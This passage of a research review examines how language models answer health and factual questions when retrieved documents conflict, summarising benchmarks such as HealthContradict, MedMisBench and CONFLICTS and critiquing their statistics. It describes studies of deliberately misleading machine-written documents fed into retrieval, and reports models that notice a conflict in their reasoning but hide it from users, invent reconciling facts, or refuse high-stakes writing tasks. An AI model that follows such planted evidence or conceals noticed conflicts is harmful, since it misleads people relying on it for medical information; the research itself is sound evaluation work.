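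Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A fixed ranking of newspapers over individuals would get that case wrong. They add that lobbying can capture institutions, and that individuals from marginalised groups can be more credible than the official view on matters that affect them.

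ConflictingQA records each page's web address, so it could support a more direct test. An experimenter could show a model each pair of paragraphs with no addresses, with the correct addresses, and with the addresses swapped. If a paragraph's win rate rose under a health agency's address and fell under a supplement shop's, the difference would measure how much the source's name affects the model's answer when the arguments are real. To interpret that difference, the experimenter would still have to judge how good each argument was, because a reputable name should matter most when the text gives the reader little to check.

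## Health questions with a known answer

A page can sway a model without misleading it, and ConflictingQA can't separate the two because its questions have no agreed answer. Health questions with an established answer can. A wrong page misleads a model if the model's answer changes from right to wrong, and a right page corrects it if the answer changes from wrong to right. Across a set of yes/no questions,

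accuracy with documents − accuracy without = share of answers that turn right − share that turn wrong

so a model can change many of its answers while its accuracy stays the same.

### Where the answers and labels come from

Researchers take most of these questions from the Health Misinformation Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a programme in which research groups test search methods on shared data. The track ran for four years and ended in 2022, according to *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* by Clarke, Maistro and colleagues. A typical question is "Should I apply ice to a burn?", and the organisers' answer is No.

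*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, describes a set of 50 questions about treatments. The organisers wrote the questions and took each answer from a web page they considered credible. Assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged how useful and credible other pages were, and whether each one supported the treatment or advised against it. They were not supposed to look at the organisers' answers. A page is labelled helpful if it supports a treatment that works or warns against one that doesn't, and harmful if it does the reverse. The assessors had time for only 35 questions, and they found no harmful pages for three of those.

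Conflicting pages are easy to find on these topics. On the track's measure, a plain keyword search scored 0.122 for returning helpful pages and 0.144 for returning harmful ones.

Later papers often call these answers expert-annotated, which makes them sound more authoritative than they are. The organisers chose them based on their "best understanding of current medical practice" (TREC, 2022) and warned against basing any medical decision on them. That is good enough for a question like "Can you use WD-40 for arthritis?", but other questions are less clear-cut. The official answer to "Can coffee help you lose weight?" is Yes, because a meta-analysis concluded that caffeine "might promote" weight loss. Documents are labelled correct if they support the official answer, regardless of the quality of their argument. One page labelled correct calls green coffee "known to be useful for weight loss",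 while a page labelled incorrect makes the arguably more careful statement that coffee cannot "magically" help people lose weight.

### One page against the model's own answer

*Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear* (Zuccon and Koopman, 2023) is an early study that tested the ChatGPT of the time on the TREC questions. Without documents, it answered 80 out of 100 correctly. Zuccon and Koopman then showed it one page at a time for 35 of the questions and told it to consider the page along with its own knowledge, and accuracy was 63%. The two figures cover different sets of questions, so the 17-point fall is only a rough estimate of the pages' effect.

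When ChatGPT reversed its answer, it usually ended up wrong. This is partly because it started out right on 80% of questions, so even if the pages had reversed right and wrong answers at the same rate, four fifths of the reversals would have been for the worse. It is more informative that the pages seldom led ChatGPT to correct a wrong answer.

In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) built a larger test from three years of the track. It has 81 questions and 920 pairs of web pages, with one page on each side of the question and no page used twice. The model reads whole pages, which average 2,347 words, more than six times the length of ConflictingQA's paragraphs. It must answer YES or NO under five conditions.

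| Model | No document | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Always answering No | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% |

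A correct web page cut GPT-4o's error rate from 22.5% to 2.5%, while an incorrect one lowered its accuracy by 13 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o without documents, but the incorrect page lowered its accuracy by 38 points, so accuracy without documents is a poor guide to how easily a page will mislead a model.

The last row is a useful check because the right answer is No for 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered No would beat every model when the page is incorrect. The incorrect page also argues for Yes on those same pairs, so a model that tends to answer Yes after reading any page will seem to have been swayed by the argument. This evidently happened with the smallest model, a version of Llama with one billion parameters, which scored between 26% and 29% in all four conditions with documents. Always answering Yes would score 26.5%.

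Llama 3.1 8B seems to have a milder form of the same problem, since even correct pages lowered its accuracy. Incorrect pages turned its answer from right to wrong on 40.3% of the pairs, and correct pages did so on 15.3%. Only the difference, 25 points, can reasonably be attributed to the page's stance. For Meditron3-8B, the same model after further training on medical text, the rate was 23.5% with incorrect pages and about 2% with correct pages, a figure inferred from the paper's other numbers. The difference is 21 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that medical training helps a model resist incorrect pages. By this rough calculation, though, most of Meditron's advantage comes from being less likely to switch to a wrong answer when shown any page, correct or not.

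They also conclude that the models fail more often by keeping a wrong answer than by giving up a right one. Meditron kept 38% of its wrong answers after reading a correct page, and gave up a little under a third of its right answers after reading an incorrect one. But it started with far fewer wrong answers, so it kept a wrong answer in about 7% of the pairs. Incorrect pages misled it in more than three times as many.

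### What 920 pairs are worth

The 920 pairs come from only 81 questions, about eleven pairs per question, and pairs on the same question are not independent. Without documents, a model gives one answer to each question, and that answer is counted once for every pair on that question. GPT-4o's 77.5% is therefore based on at most 81 answers. Its margin of error is at least nine points either way, so it can't be distinguished from the 73.5% for always answering No.

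With documents the outcomes can differ within a question, but they will still resemble each other. The formula for reports with correlated errors gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If outcomes on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 920 pairs are worth

920 / (1 + 10.4 × 0.5) ≈ 150

independent ones. GPT-4o's changes of 13 points or more would probably survive that. Many of the smaller differences would not, and Zhang and colleagues use a significance test that treats every pair as separate. They report p = 0.006 for Meditron's lead of 4.5 points over Llama without documents, though a lead of that size amounts to 41 pairs and could come from four questions. (One of the 81 isn't a question at all. It begins "Find documents that discuss using antidepressants", and the models still had to reply YES or NO.)

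As with ConflictingQA, models may seem gullible partly because they are following instructions, since any prompt that contains a page tells the model to answer from "the given contextual knowledge". In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) note that sticking to the supplied text may generally be desirable in medicine, but that the text can contradict the model's own knowledge or its safety rules. Instructions can't be the whole explanation, however, because ChatGPT still lost accuracy when Zuccon and Koopman told it not to rely on the page alone.

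### Harmful pages and deliberately misleading ones

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, tested how models respond to web pages that happen to be wrong and to documents written to deceive. They used 22 TREC questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other health topics. The eight types of document were helpful pages, harmful pages and six kinds of machine-written text that promotes the wrong answer. The models wrote ordinary replies, and Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the stance of each.

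The table gives the share of replies that agreed with the official answer when the user asked a neutral question. The first figure in each cell is for general health topics and the second for COVID-19.

| Model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page | Most damaging machine-written type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.6 / 86.3 | 98.7 / 94.8 | 43.4 / 80.2 | 2.6 / 31.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 / 86.3 | 98.2 / 95.3 | 37.7 / 70.3 | 4.4 / 19.2 |
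| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 / 86.3 | 97.4 / 92.8 | 36.0 / 66.2 | 0.9 / 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0 / 86.3 | 92.6 / 92.8 | 33.7 / 62.0 | 1.3 / 23.3 |
| Phi-4 | 66.7 / 95.3 | 96.5 / 93.3 | 34.8 / 63.7 | 2.2 / 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6 / 90.8 | 93.9 / 91.2 | 38.3 / 57.9 | 0.4 / 19.2 |

The figures without documents come from so few questions that a single answer moves them by about four points. The other figures come from many documents per question, so the answers behind them are not independent, which is also a problem in HealthContradict. But the gaps between the columns are far too large for sampling error to explain, and they appear in all six models.

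GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 usually answered questions on general health topics correctly without documents, but their accuracy fell below 50% when they were given one harmful page. This is less surprising because Amirshahi and colleagues used only harmful pages on these topics that the assessors had rated as having good or excellent credibility. A careful reader with no other source might have believed some of them too.

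The results in the last column are harder to excuse. On general topics, the models gave the official answer less than 5% of the time, although they had mostly known it. But the effect of the machine-written documents varied a great deal by type. With the least damaging type, the models gave the official answer on general topics between 55% and 63% of the time, well above the figures for real harmful pages. So a document written to deceive isn't necessarily more persuasive than an honest mistake.

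### COVID-19 and other topics

Wrong documents swayed every model less on COVID-19 questions than on the others. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models more thoroughly against misinformation about the pandemic than against myths about duct tape and warts. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

The models may have been more confident in their answers about COVID-19 treatments, since their training data includes several years of discussion of the subject. In *ClashEval*, models accepted false text less often when they were more confident. GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both sets of questions without documents, but that doesn't show it was equally confident about them.

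The COVID-19 questions also use a different kind of page, news articles from the first months of the pandemic, while the other questions use pages from a general web crawl. News reports on an untested treatment may be more tentative than a page that recommends a home remedy. But the most damaging machine-written documents also did less harm on COVID-19 questions, so the kind of page can't be the whole explanation. A tendency to answer "no" when asked whether a new treatment works might also contribute. If most of the cures proposed in early 2020 were useless, a model with this tendency would do well on the COVID-19 questions whatever documents it was given.

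### Both sides in the prompt

In HealthContradict, giving GPT-4o both the correct page and the incorrect one raised its accuracy from 77.5% to about 88%, averaged over the two page orders. Its accuracy was 13 points higher when the correct page came first. The same pairs lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 77.9% to 57%. A search system that shows a model both sides of a question may therefore raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

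Amirshahi and colleagues tested mixed sets, which paired each misleading document with a helpful page, only on GPT-4.1. On general health questions phrased in line with the official answer, the model agreed with that answer 92.5% of the time with no documents and 1.7% with only the most damaging type of document. Adding a helpful page raised agreement to 39.1% when it came before the damaging document and 45.0% when it came after. The helpful page therefore reversed less than half of the drop, and agreement stayed below the 50% expected from random guessing. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that helpful evidence can preserve the model's robustness.

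The researchers also tested sets of ten passages. When eight helpful passages came before two misleading ones, GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question correctly. When eight passages of the most damaging type came before two helpful ones, it answered 25% of COVID-19 questions and 4% of the others correctly, even when the user's wording favoured the official answer. The larger group always came first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of number from the effect of position. The spacing of the percentages also suggests that only 16 COVID-19 questions and 23 others remained in this part of the study.

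In a third version, a ranking model chose the ten passages, and more than 90% of them were misleading machine-written text. GPT-4.1's agreement with the official answer on neutral questions fell to 25% for COVID-19 and 13% for general health. Amirshahi and colleagues see the search step as the main weak point, and a ranking model that can't separate good medical advice from bad is a problem. But they had supplied six machine-written documents for every helpful page, so nearly four fifths of the collection was misleading before the ranking began, which would rarely be true of an ordinary web search.

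### What the user already believes

Amirshahi and colleagues phrased each question in three ways. In the neutral version, they asked only whether the treatment works. In the other two, they added an opinion, either "My doctor told me that" it works or "I've heard that" it works, followed by "I don't believe that. Right?" The opinion is right or wrong depending on the official answer.

A user's wrong opinion reduced GPT-4.1's agreement with the official answer most when the model had no document. On general topics, the model agreed with the official answer 92.5% of the time when the user's opinion was right and 66.7% when it was wrong. A helpful document reduced that gap from 26 points to about 4. With a harmful document, the gap was 18 points, because the document and the user's wrong opinion both pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

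The tables contain many exceptions to the paper's claim that models always do best when the user's opinion is right, less well when the question is neutral, and worst when the opinion is wrong. For example, GPT-5 with a helpful page on COVID-19 agreed with the official answer 86.0% of the time when the user's opinion was right and 95.8% when it was wrong. In the templates, a user who wrongly trusts a treatment always cites a doctor, while a user who wrongly doubts one has only their own suspicion, so some of the apparent effect of the user's belief may be deference to the doctor.

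### When the evidence changes sides

Amirshahi (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, adds a second study in which five models judged whether claims were true. The claims came from Check-COVID, a benchmark for checking scientific claims, and Emergent, a collection of rumours from the news. The models often reversed their verdicts when the evidence switched sides. When they were given evidence for both sides, their verdicts were unstable and depended partly on the order of that evidence. Amirshahi takes this as a sign that models repeat the stance of a document without assessing its credibility, and that the weakness isn't confined to health.

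A model should not change its verdict when only the order of the evidence changes, however the task is interpreted, but reversing a verdict when the evidence switches sides is not necessarily a fault. If the task is to decide whether the supplied evidence supports a claim, the verdict should reverse with the evidence. If the task is to decide whether the claim is true, a reversal may still be reasonable when the new evidence is strong and the model had little basis for its original answer. It is a mistake when a weak document overturns a well-founded answer. To detect that mistake, an experimenter would need both strong and weak evidence on each side, to check whether the strong evidence reverses more verdicts.

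The thesis also reports that a single helpful document in an otherwise misleading set greatly improves a model's answers. That fits the results for pairs, where one of the two documents was helpful. It doesn't fit the results for sets of ten well, since two helpful passages barely improved GPT-4.1's answers to general health questions when the other eight were of the most damaging type.

### Models from 2026

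The newest model named in these yes/no tests is GPT-5, from 2025. For later models, the closest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added a false sentence supporting one wrong option to each of 10,932 medical questions. Averaged over eleven model set-ups, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the models gave wrong answers to 51.5% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. In most of these cases they switched to the option that the false sentence supported, so general confusion explains only a small part of the loss.

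More reasoning helped some models and hurt others. The table gives the percentage of right answers that each model lost after one false sentence.

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.5% | 54.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly with false sentences written by another Gemini model. Its losses were almost the same when GPT-5.4 wrote new sentences for 600 of the questions, so the use of a Gemini model as the writer doesn't seem to explain the poor result.

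Zhou and colleagues also tested mixed evidence, with a true sentence for the right option and a false one for each of the others. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text. But accuracy alone doesn't show how much the added text changed the models' answers. The models lost 18.7% of the answers they had got right, and corrected enough others to keep the average nearly unchanged. The losses ranged from 4.2% for GPT-5.4 with more reasoning to 52.0% for the worst of the open models.

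The apparent source also mattered. The models lost 69.5% of their right answers when false sentences were attributed to a clinical authority, 65.2% when the sentences were unattributed, and 18.5% when they were presented as a patient's own claims. As in the experiments on bare endorsements, unattributed claims misled the models nearly as often as those attributed to an authority.

A panel of clinicians and medical researchers reviewed 89 of the test items. In 84.3% of their judgments, the official answer was still right after the false sentence was added. Changing the answer may have been defensible on a minority of items, but far too few to explain a loss of half the right answers. The panel also judged that 38.2% of the replies it reviewed could cause serious harm. But 84% of the reviewed replies were wrong, a higher proportion than in the whole benchmark, so 38.2% overstates how often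 replies in general would be dangerous.

Warning the models that the added text might be false reduced the share of right answers they lost by only 10 to 14 points. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web cut its losses on the hardest group of questions from 81.5% to 16.1%, while the smaller Flash-Lite still lost 40.7%. Those questions come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a widely discussed public benchmark, so some of the improvement may have come from finding the answers online rather than from checking the false claim.

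## Answers that report the disagreement

In nearly every test described so far, the model picks an answer. But on a question such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, many people would rather have an account of the dispute.

Forcing models to choose between Yes and No can reveal even a slight preference for one paragraph. If Wan and colleagues had let the models write freely, a model could have answered every question with "experts disagree", and the edits to the paragraphs might have had no visible effect. Some uses of language models also require a decision. For example, an agent shopping for someone who avoids carcinogens has to decide whether to buy a diet drink.

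An agent could still mention the conflict while it acts, or stop and ask. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents whose memory conflicted with their stored procedures. The agents stated the conflict in 5.1% of 1,383 runs and stopped to ask in 5.9%. When an agent settled the conflict by calling a tool (sending a command to other software), the command was its entire output 98.8% of the time. That format leaves no room for an explanation, so the low rate may reflect how people build agents more than what models would report given the space. An instruction meant to settle the conflicts made one model, GPT-OSS, raise them less often, in 11 of 53 written replies, down from 31 of 79 without it.

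The main argument against a forced choice is that it gives the same score to models that behave very differently. In ConflictingQA, a model that would describe both sides if the prompt allowed it can get the same Yes as a model that would write a confident Yes under any prompt. A forced choice also treats pages that answer different questions as if they disagreed, as with the coral snakes. Adding a third option only partly helps, since about half of the models in the experiments with invented sources hardly used "Can't be answered" even when it was the best reply.

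### Five kinds of disagreement

How an answer should describe a disagreement depends on why the pages differ. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in CONFLICTS, a Google benchmark of 458 search queries from ConflictingQA and other datasets, with about nine search results each. Two annotators sorted each query into one of five types and settled their differences by discussion, and a third reviewed the result.

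| Type | Queries | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When the Titanic set sail ("10 April 1912" and "April 1912") | A direct answer that expresses no doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Whether public transport is faster than driving in cities | The partial answers combined, with no suggestion of a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Whether fasting is good for people with diabetes | A neutral summary of the opposing views |
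| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage | The latest figure, with older ones optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | When a television season came out (one page gives the date of the finale) | The correct answer, ignoring the wrong page |

Only the third type calls for an answer that reports a dispute. Public transport may be faster in one city and slower in another, so a good answer to that question explains what it depends on. The scheme also penalises unnecessary hedging, so a model that expressed doubt about when the Titanic sailed would fail that item.

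Six model set-ups wrote answers with citations, and another language model judged whether each answer was of the expected kind. That model's judgments matched human ones on 89 of 100 answers. With a plain prompt, 59.4% to 68.3% of answers were of the expected kind. Having the model predict the type before answering added 9 points on average. Doing both in one step added about 7 points according to the paper's results table, or 5.5 according to its text. Giving the model the annotators' label added 24 points.

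The averages hide large differences between the types. These are the percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on.

| Type | Plain prompt | Model predicts the type first | Model receives the annotators' type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

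Almost all the gain from predicting the type came from questions with conflicting opinions, where it improved the result on about 43 of 115. It worsened the result on about six questions with no conflict. With the plain prompt, answers to questions with conflicting opinions typically gave a single viewpoint or strongly favoured one. The scores in the last column are weaker evidence than they appear because each type has one expected response, so giving the model the label comes close to giving it the judge's criterion. They do show that the models could write a balanced summary. The models had more trouble recognising when to write one, since even the best predicted the type correctly only 65.3% of the time.

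Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated both tests on 406 of the queries. A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, predicted the type correctly for 70.0% of them. They again used Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning, to write the answers. It gave the expected kind of answer 87.9% of the time with a plain prompt, 91.6% with a predicted type and 95.3% with the annotators' type. The original paper reported 65.7% for the same model with the plain prompt, which suggests that these scores depend heavily on the judge.

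The benefit of predicting the type also disappeared when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge, but the benefit of being given the annotators' type remained. Khatri and colleagues found that their main judge agreed with people on 92% of 100 answers. But about 90% of those answers were of the expected kind, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them almost as often. There is good evidence that knowing why pages differ improves an answer, but weaker evidence that a model's own guess about the reason does.

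### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can report a dispute on one point and take a side on another. ConflictScore therefore scores each claim separately. Liu and colleagues compute it in three steps:

- A language model splits the answer into short factual claims.
- It compares every claim with every document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it.
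- Two formulas turn the labels into scores.

CS-C = claims with both a supporting and a contradicting document / all claims

CS-R = average over all claims of: contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better. Suppose that an answer about aspartame makes three claims and that the model had four documents.

| Claim | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 | Share contradicting |
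|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspartame is linked to cancer | Supports | Supports | Contradicts | Contradicts | 2/4 |
| Aspartame causes the extra cancers | Supports | Contradicts | Contradicts | Contradicts | 3/4 |
| The US has approved aspartame | Supports | Irrelevant | Supports | Irrelevant | 0/2 |

Two of the three claims have documents on both sides, so CS-C is 2/3, or about 0.67. CS-R is (0.5 + 0.75 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42.

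If the sentence "Some studies link aspartame to cancer, while others find no link" replaces the first two claims, every document supports at least part of it, so both scores fall to zero, as they should for a fair answer. But the first step might split that sentence into two claims, one about the studies that found a link and one about the studies that didn't. If two documents then count as contradicting each claim, CS-C goes back up to 0.67 and CS-R to 0.33. The same sentence can therefore score perfectly or poorly depending on how the software splits it.

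CS-C also misses claims that every document contradicts. Such a claim has no supporting document, so it doesn't count as conflicting. Adding one to an answer lowers CS-C, because the total number of claims goes up. CS-R gives that claim the worst possible value, 1, which is a good reason to report both scores.

Liu and colleagues gave three models pages on both sides of 100 ConflictingQA questions and had them write three-paragraph reports. One prompt didn't mention conflict, a second told the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and a third added detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source. The table gives CS-C.

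| Model | Plain prompt | Told to hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims had documents on both sides, regardless of the prompt. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often commit to one side even when told to acknowledge conflicts. They also suspect that the splitting problem affects the result, because a rule about attribution encourages sentences such as "A reports X; B reports Y", and each half may count as a conflicting claim. This could hide an improvement in the reports. It is hard to know whether a score of 0.5 is bad without scores for reports that people have judged to be balanced.

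The task also differs from ConflictingQA's in that the model had to write a report on the question's main subject and was not given the question. For "Is infinite scrolling a good web design technique?", the model would write about infinite scrolling in general, and many claims in the report might have little to do with whether it is a good technique.

CS-R was between 0.14 and 0.19. Dividing it by CS-C shows that, for a typical conflicting claim, at most about a third of the relevant documents disagreed. The models may have tended to repeat what most pages supported, or the generous rule on partial support may have inflated the number of supporting documents.

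### More than two answers

Other benchmarks cover disagreements that aren't between Yes and No. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* found conflicting search results for about 25% of unambiguous questions. Its annotators also explained why they chose one answer over the others. The most common reason was that more results supported it, followed by trust in the source and by common sense. Few annotators relied on the date.

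The questions with conflicting results had 2.47 different answers on average, and only 29% had an answer that at least half of the results supported. Annotators who followed the majority were therefore often choosing the most common answer even though fewer than half of the results supported it. The dataset, QACC, treats one annotator's choice as the correct answer to each question, so a model that also picks the most common answer will often score well, whether or not that answer is right. However, telling models to take a majority vote had little effect. On the questions with conflicting results, the rate of exact matches fell from 42.5% to 40.6% for GPT-4o-mini and rose from 35.8% to 37.7% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

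A question about the birth year of Michael Jordan has at least two correct answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 ambiguous questions, many of which also come with false or irrelevant documents. In the Jordan example, one document falsely gives 1998. To score a point, a model has to give every valid answer and none of the false ones. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, at 32.6%. Assigning each document to a separate copy of the model and having the copies debate raised its score only to 34.4%.

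Wang and colleagues also took questions with two valid answers, kept one document supporting the first answer and increased the number supporting the second from one to three. Scores with the ordinary prompt fell by up to 8 points, apparently because the models left out the answer with less support. Repeating one answer can therefore make a model omit another correct answer, even when no document contradicts it. A yes/no test can't detect this because it allows only one answer.

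A reply can also report that sources disagree without making clear what they disagree about. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) describes NatConfQA, a set of 677 questions that annotators made from fact-checking data on climate and health. The annotators also marked which pairs of answers conflict. Dogs, cats and ferrets can all be correct answers to which pets may test positive for the virus that causes COVID-19, but 0.45°C and 0.8°C are conflicting answers to how much of the same warming greenhouse gases caused.

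Without instructions to look for conflicts, eight models pointed out between 37.8% (GPT-4o) and 67.8% (o3) of the conflicting pairs. Adding that instruction raised these figures by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points. It helped least on questions where only some of the answers conflicted, raising the average from 46.0% to 53.3%, while the average on yes/no questions rose from 54.5% to 71.3%. Yes/no tests may therefore overstate how well models spot conflicts in more complicated questions. The instruction also slightly worsened answers to questions without conflicts, as predicting the conflict type did in CONFLICTS.

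An annotator examined 160 of the replies written without the instruction and found errors in half of them. Of the faulty replies, 42% gave only one of the answers, 17% merged the answers into a general statement (for instance by averaging two numbers), and 13% invented information to reconcile them. A model that must answer Yes or No can make only the first of these errors. Inventing information is arguably the worst, because it gives the reader a false explanation of why the sources differ.

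ConfRAG tests whether a model can work out which documents agree. In *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,814 questions with nearly ten web documents each. For 57.2% of the questions, some answers explicitly contradicted each other. They gave models five documents for a question and told them how many viewpoints there were. The models had to group the documents by viewpoint and summarise each group's answer and reasons. On a scale where 1 means the groups match the annotators' exactly, GPT-4.1 scored 0.466 and people scored 0.691.

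Formatting errors may explain much of the gap between GPT-4.1 and people. GPT-4.1 put a document in two groups, left one out or made a similar mistake in 23.7% of its replies, and such replies appear to score zero. If so, its average on the remaining replies would be 0.466 / 0.763, or about 0.61. By that estimate, invalid groupings account for roughly two thirds of the gap, unless they were concentrated on the hardest questions. For GPT-4.1, Yuan and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their claim that formatting is not the main obstacle.

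Its summaries also covered the different answers less well as the number of viewpoints grew, scoring 0.48 with two viewpoints and 0.32 with four. Yuan and colleagues warn that people could misuse this kind of grouping to create the appearance of a balanced debate on matters where scientists agree. For a health question such as whether to put ice on a burn, a search may return pages on both sides, but a summary of the two camps would serve the reader worse than a plain No.

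### Whether noticing a conflict changes the answer

In a multiple-choice experiment by Luo and colleagues, each model wrote a justification of two to four sentences and then picked an option. Every model stuck to its own correct answer more often when it mentioned in the justification that the document conflicted with what it had learned.

This doesn't prove that mentioning the conflict protected the answer, because obvious errors are easier for a model both to point out and to reject. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues put the false documents into realistic writing tasks. Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, so users get the fewest warnings about the errors they are least likely to catch. Plausibility could therefore explain much of the link between flagging a conflict and resisting the false document.

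Some models, especially Gemini and Qwen, mentioned the conflict and gave the document's wrong answer anyway. Gemini and the two open models also flagged conflicts more often in their reasoning than in the justification the user would see, while Claude Sonnet 5 flagged them more often in the justification. A test that counts mentions in either place can therefore overstate how often users learn of a conflict. For instance, the scoring instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) accept a conflict as identified if the agent mentions it "in its reasoning or answer".

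The models also handled false documents differently on the writing tasks. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and had the highest rate of correcting the false claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others but was less likely to flag the conflict when it did them. A forced-choice question would not reveal this difference, which matters a great deal to someone drafting a health leaflet.

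These experiments set a document against what the model already knew. Evidence on conflicts within the input is more limited, but it also suggests that models can often recognise conflicts they don't report. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible instructions. They acknowledged the conflict in 72% of replies when asked about it directly, but in only 22% of ordinary replies. Another 36% of ordinary replies mentioned some tension without saying that the instructions were incompatible. For conflicting documents, *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes ordinary systems as silently choosing one source. With the paper's own method, a Qwen model stated the conflict in 38.8% of cases and a Llama model in 30.5%.

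Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether telling a model about the conflict improves its answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with ten Google results per question and two answer options. The model answered each question, used ConflictScore to check its answer for conflicts, and then answered again after seeing the result. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 84.2% to 85.2%.

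On the questions where the check found a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and spoiled 5 of its 171 right ones. GPT-4.1-mini corrected 16 of 43 and spoiled 8 of 207. One of the spoiled answers concerned chewing gum in Singapore, where the law bans importing and selling it but not chewing it. The check had found the disagreement, but the model still switched to the answer given by the larger group of pages, which said that chewing was illegal too.

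A prompt that only asked Gemini to use the evidence carefully raised its accuracy to 86.8%, which accounts for part of its improvement. The experiment also had no condition in which the model answered twice without the conflict report, so a second attempt alone might explain some of the rest.

Agents that can search further have less reason to settle on the first answer they find. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible document with a wrong answer to a collection that still contained the true records, which lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 48 points in one research system. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) found that agents often came across the conflicting information early and didn't follow it up. A prompt telling them when to stop and report a problem made them report more often, but it also lowered their accuracy in most combinations of agent and dataset.
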